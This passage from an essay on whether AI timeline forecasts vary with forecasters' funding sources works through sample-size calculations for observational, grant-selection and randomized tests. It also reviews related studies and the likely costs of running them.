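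AI forecasting has far fewer. With three organizations on each side and 20 forecasts from each, a study could reliably detect only an effect of at least about 1.3 standard deviations, or 26 years in the example above. The true minimum is probably larger, because the formula underestimates it when there are so few organizations. Resolved questions have the same problem. If the errors on the tournament's 38 resolved questions had a correlation of 0.3, those questions would provide about as much information as three independent ones.

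The selection test is less demanding. If 30% of early forecasters and 20% of equally good late forecasters win grants, about 290 applicants of each kind would be enough to detect the difference. A large funder might have that many applications, though probably not that many from people who had already published a date.

The randomized experiment needs even fewer people, because subtracting each person's first answer from their second removes most of the variation between forecasters. If the correlation between first and second answers is $r$, this multiplies the required number of people by $2(1-r)$.

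| Correlation between first and second answers | People needed in each half |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 697 |
| 0.7 | 419 |
| 0.9 | 140 |
| 0.95 | 70 |

A correlation of 0.9 between people's two answers is plausible if they give both in one sitting. But people like to seem consistent, so someone who has just written down 2040 may be reluctant to change it. If this reluctance reduced the effect from 0.15 to 0.10, the experiment would need 314 people in each half instead of 140.

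The 52 AI experts in the study by Karger and colleagues would not be enough. LEAP's panel might be, since its first published results included 339 experts, or about 170 for each half. Its members are also used to repeated questions. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel a question it had asked a year earlier, so it could calculate how closely the two sets of answers agreed. However, many panelists may already know who funds the panel, which would make it hard to vary what they believe about the sponsor.

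### Whether anyone has run such a test

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether AI forecasts differ by funder, for any of these mechanisms. The closest research is on AI papers rather than forecasts. Gnewuch (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, found that industry-funded papers had more influence and increasingly cited one another, but measured citations rather than the papers' conclusions. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) looked for conflicts of interest in research on language technology. If industry-funded forecasters also rely mainly on each other's work, their errors will be more closely correlated and a test will need even more organizations.

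At the $100 an hour that Karger and colleagues paid, a two-hour experiment with 280 people would cost $56,000 in fees, which is small compared with the grants described earlier. The selection test would cost even less, but only the funders have the application records. Coefficient Giving has the largest collection and would also be an obvious place to ask for funding. Readers could suspect a funding effect in a test it paid for, unless the researchers published their methods in advance and had the right to publish the results whatever they were.
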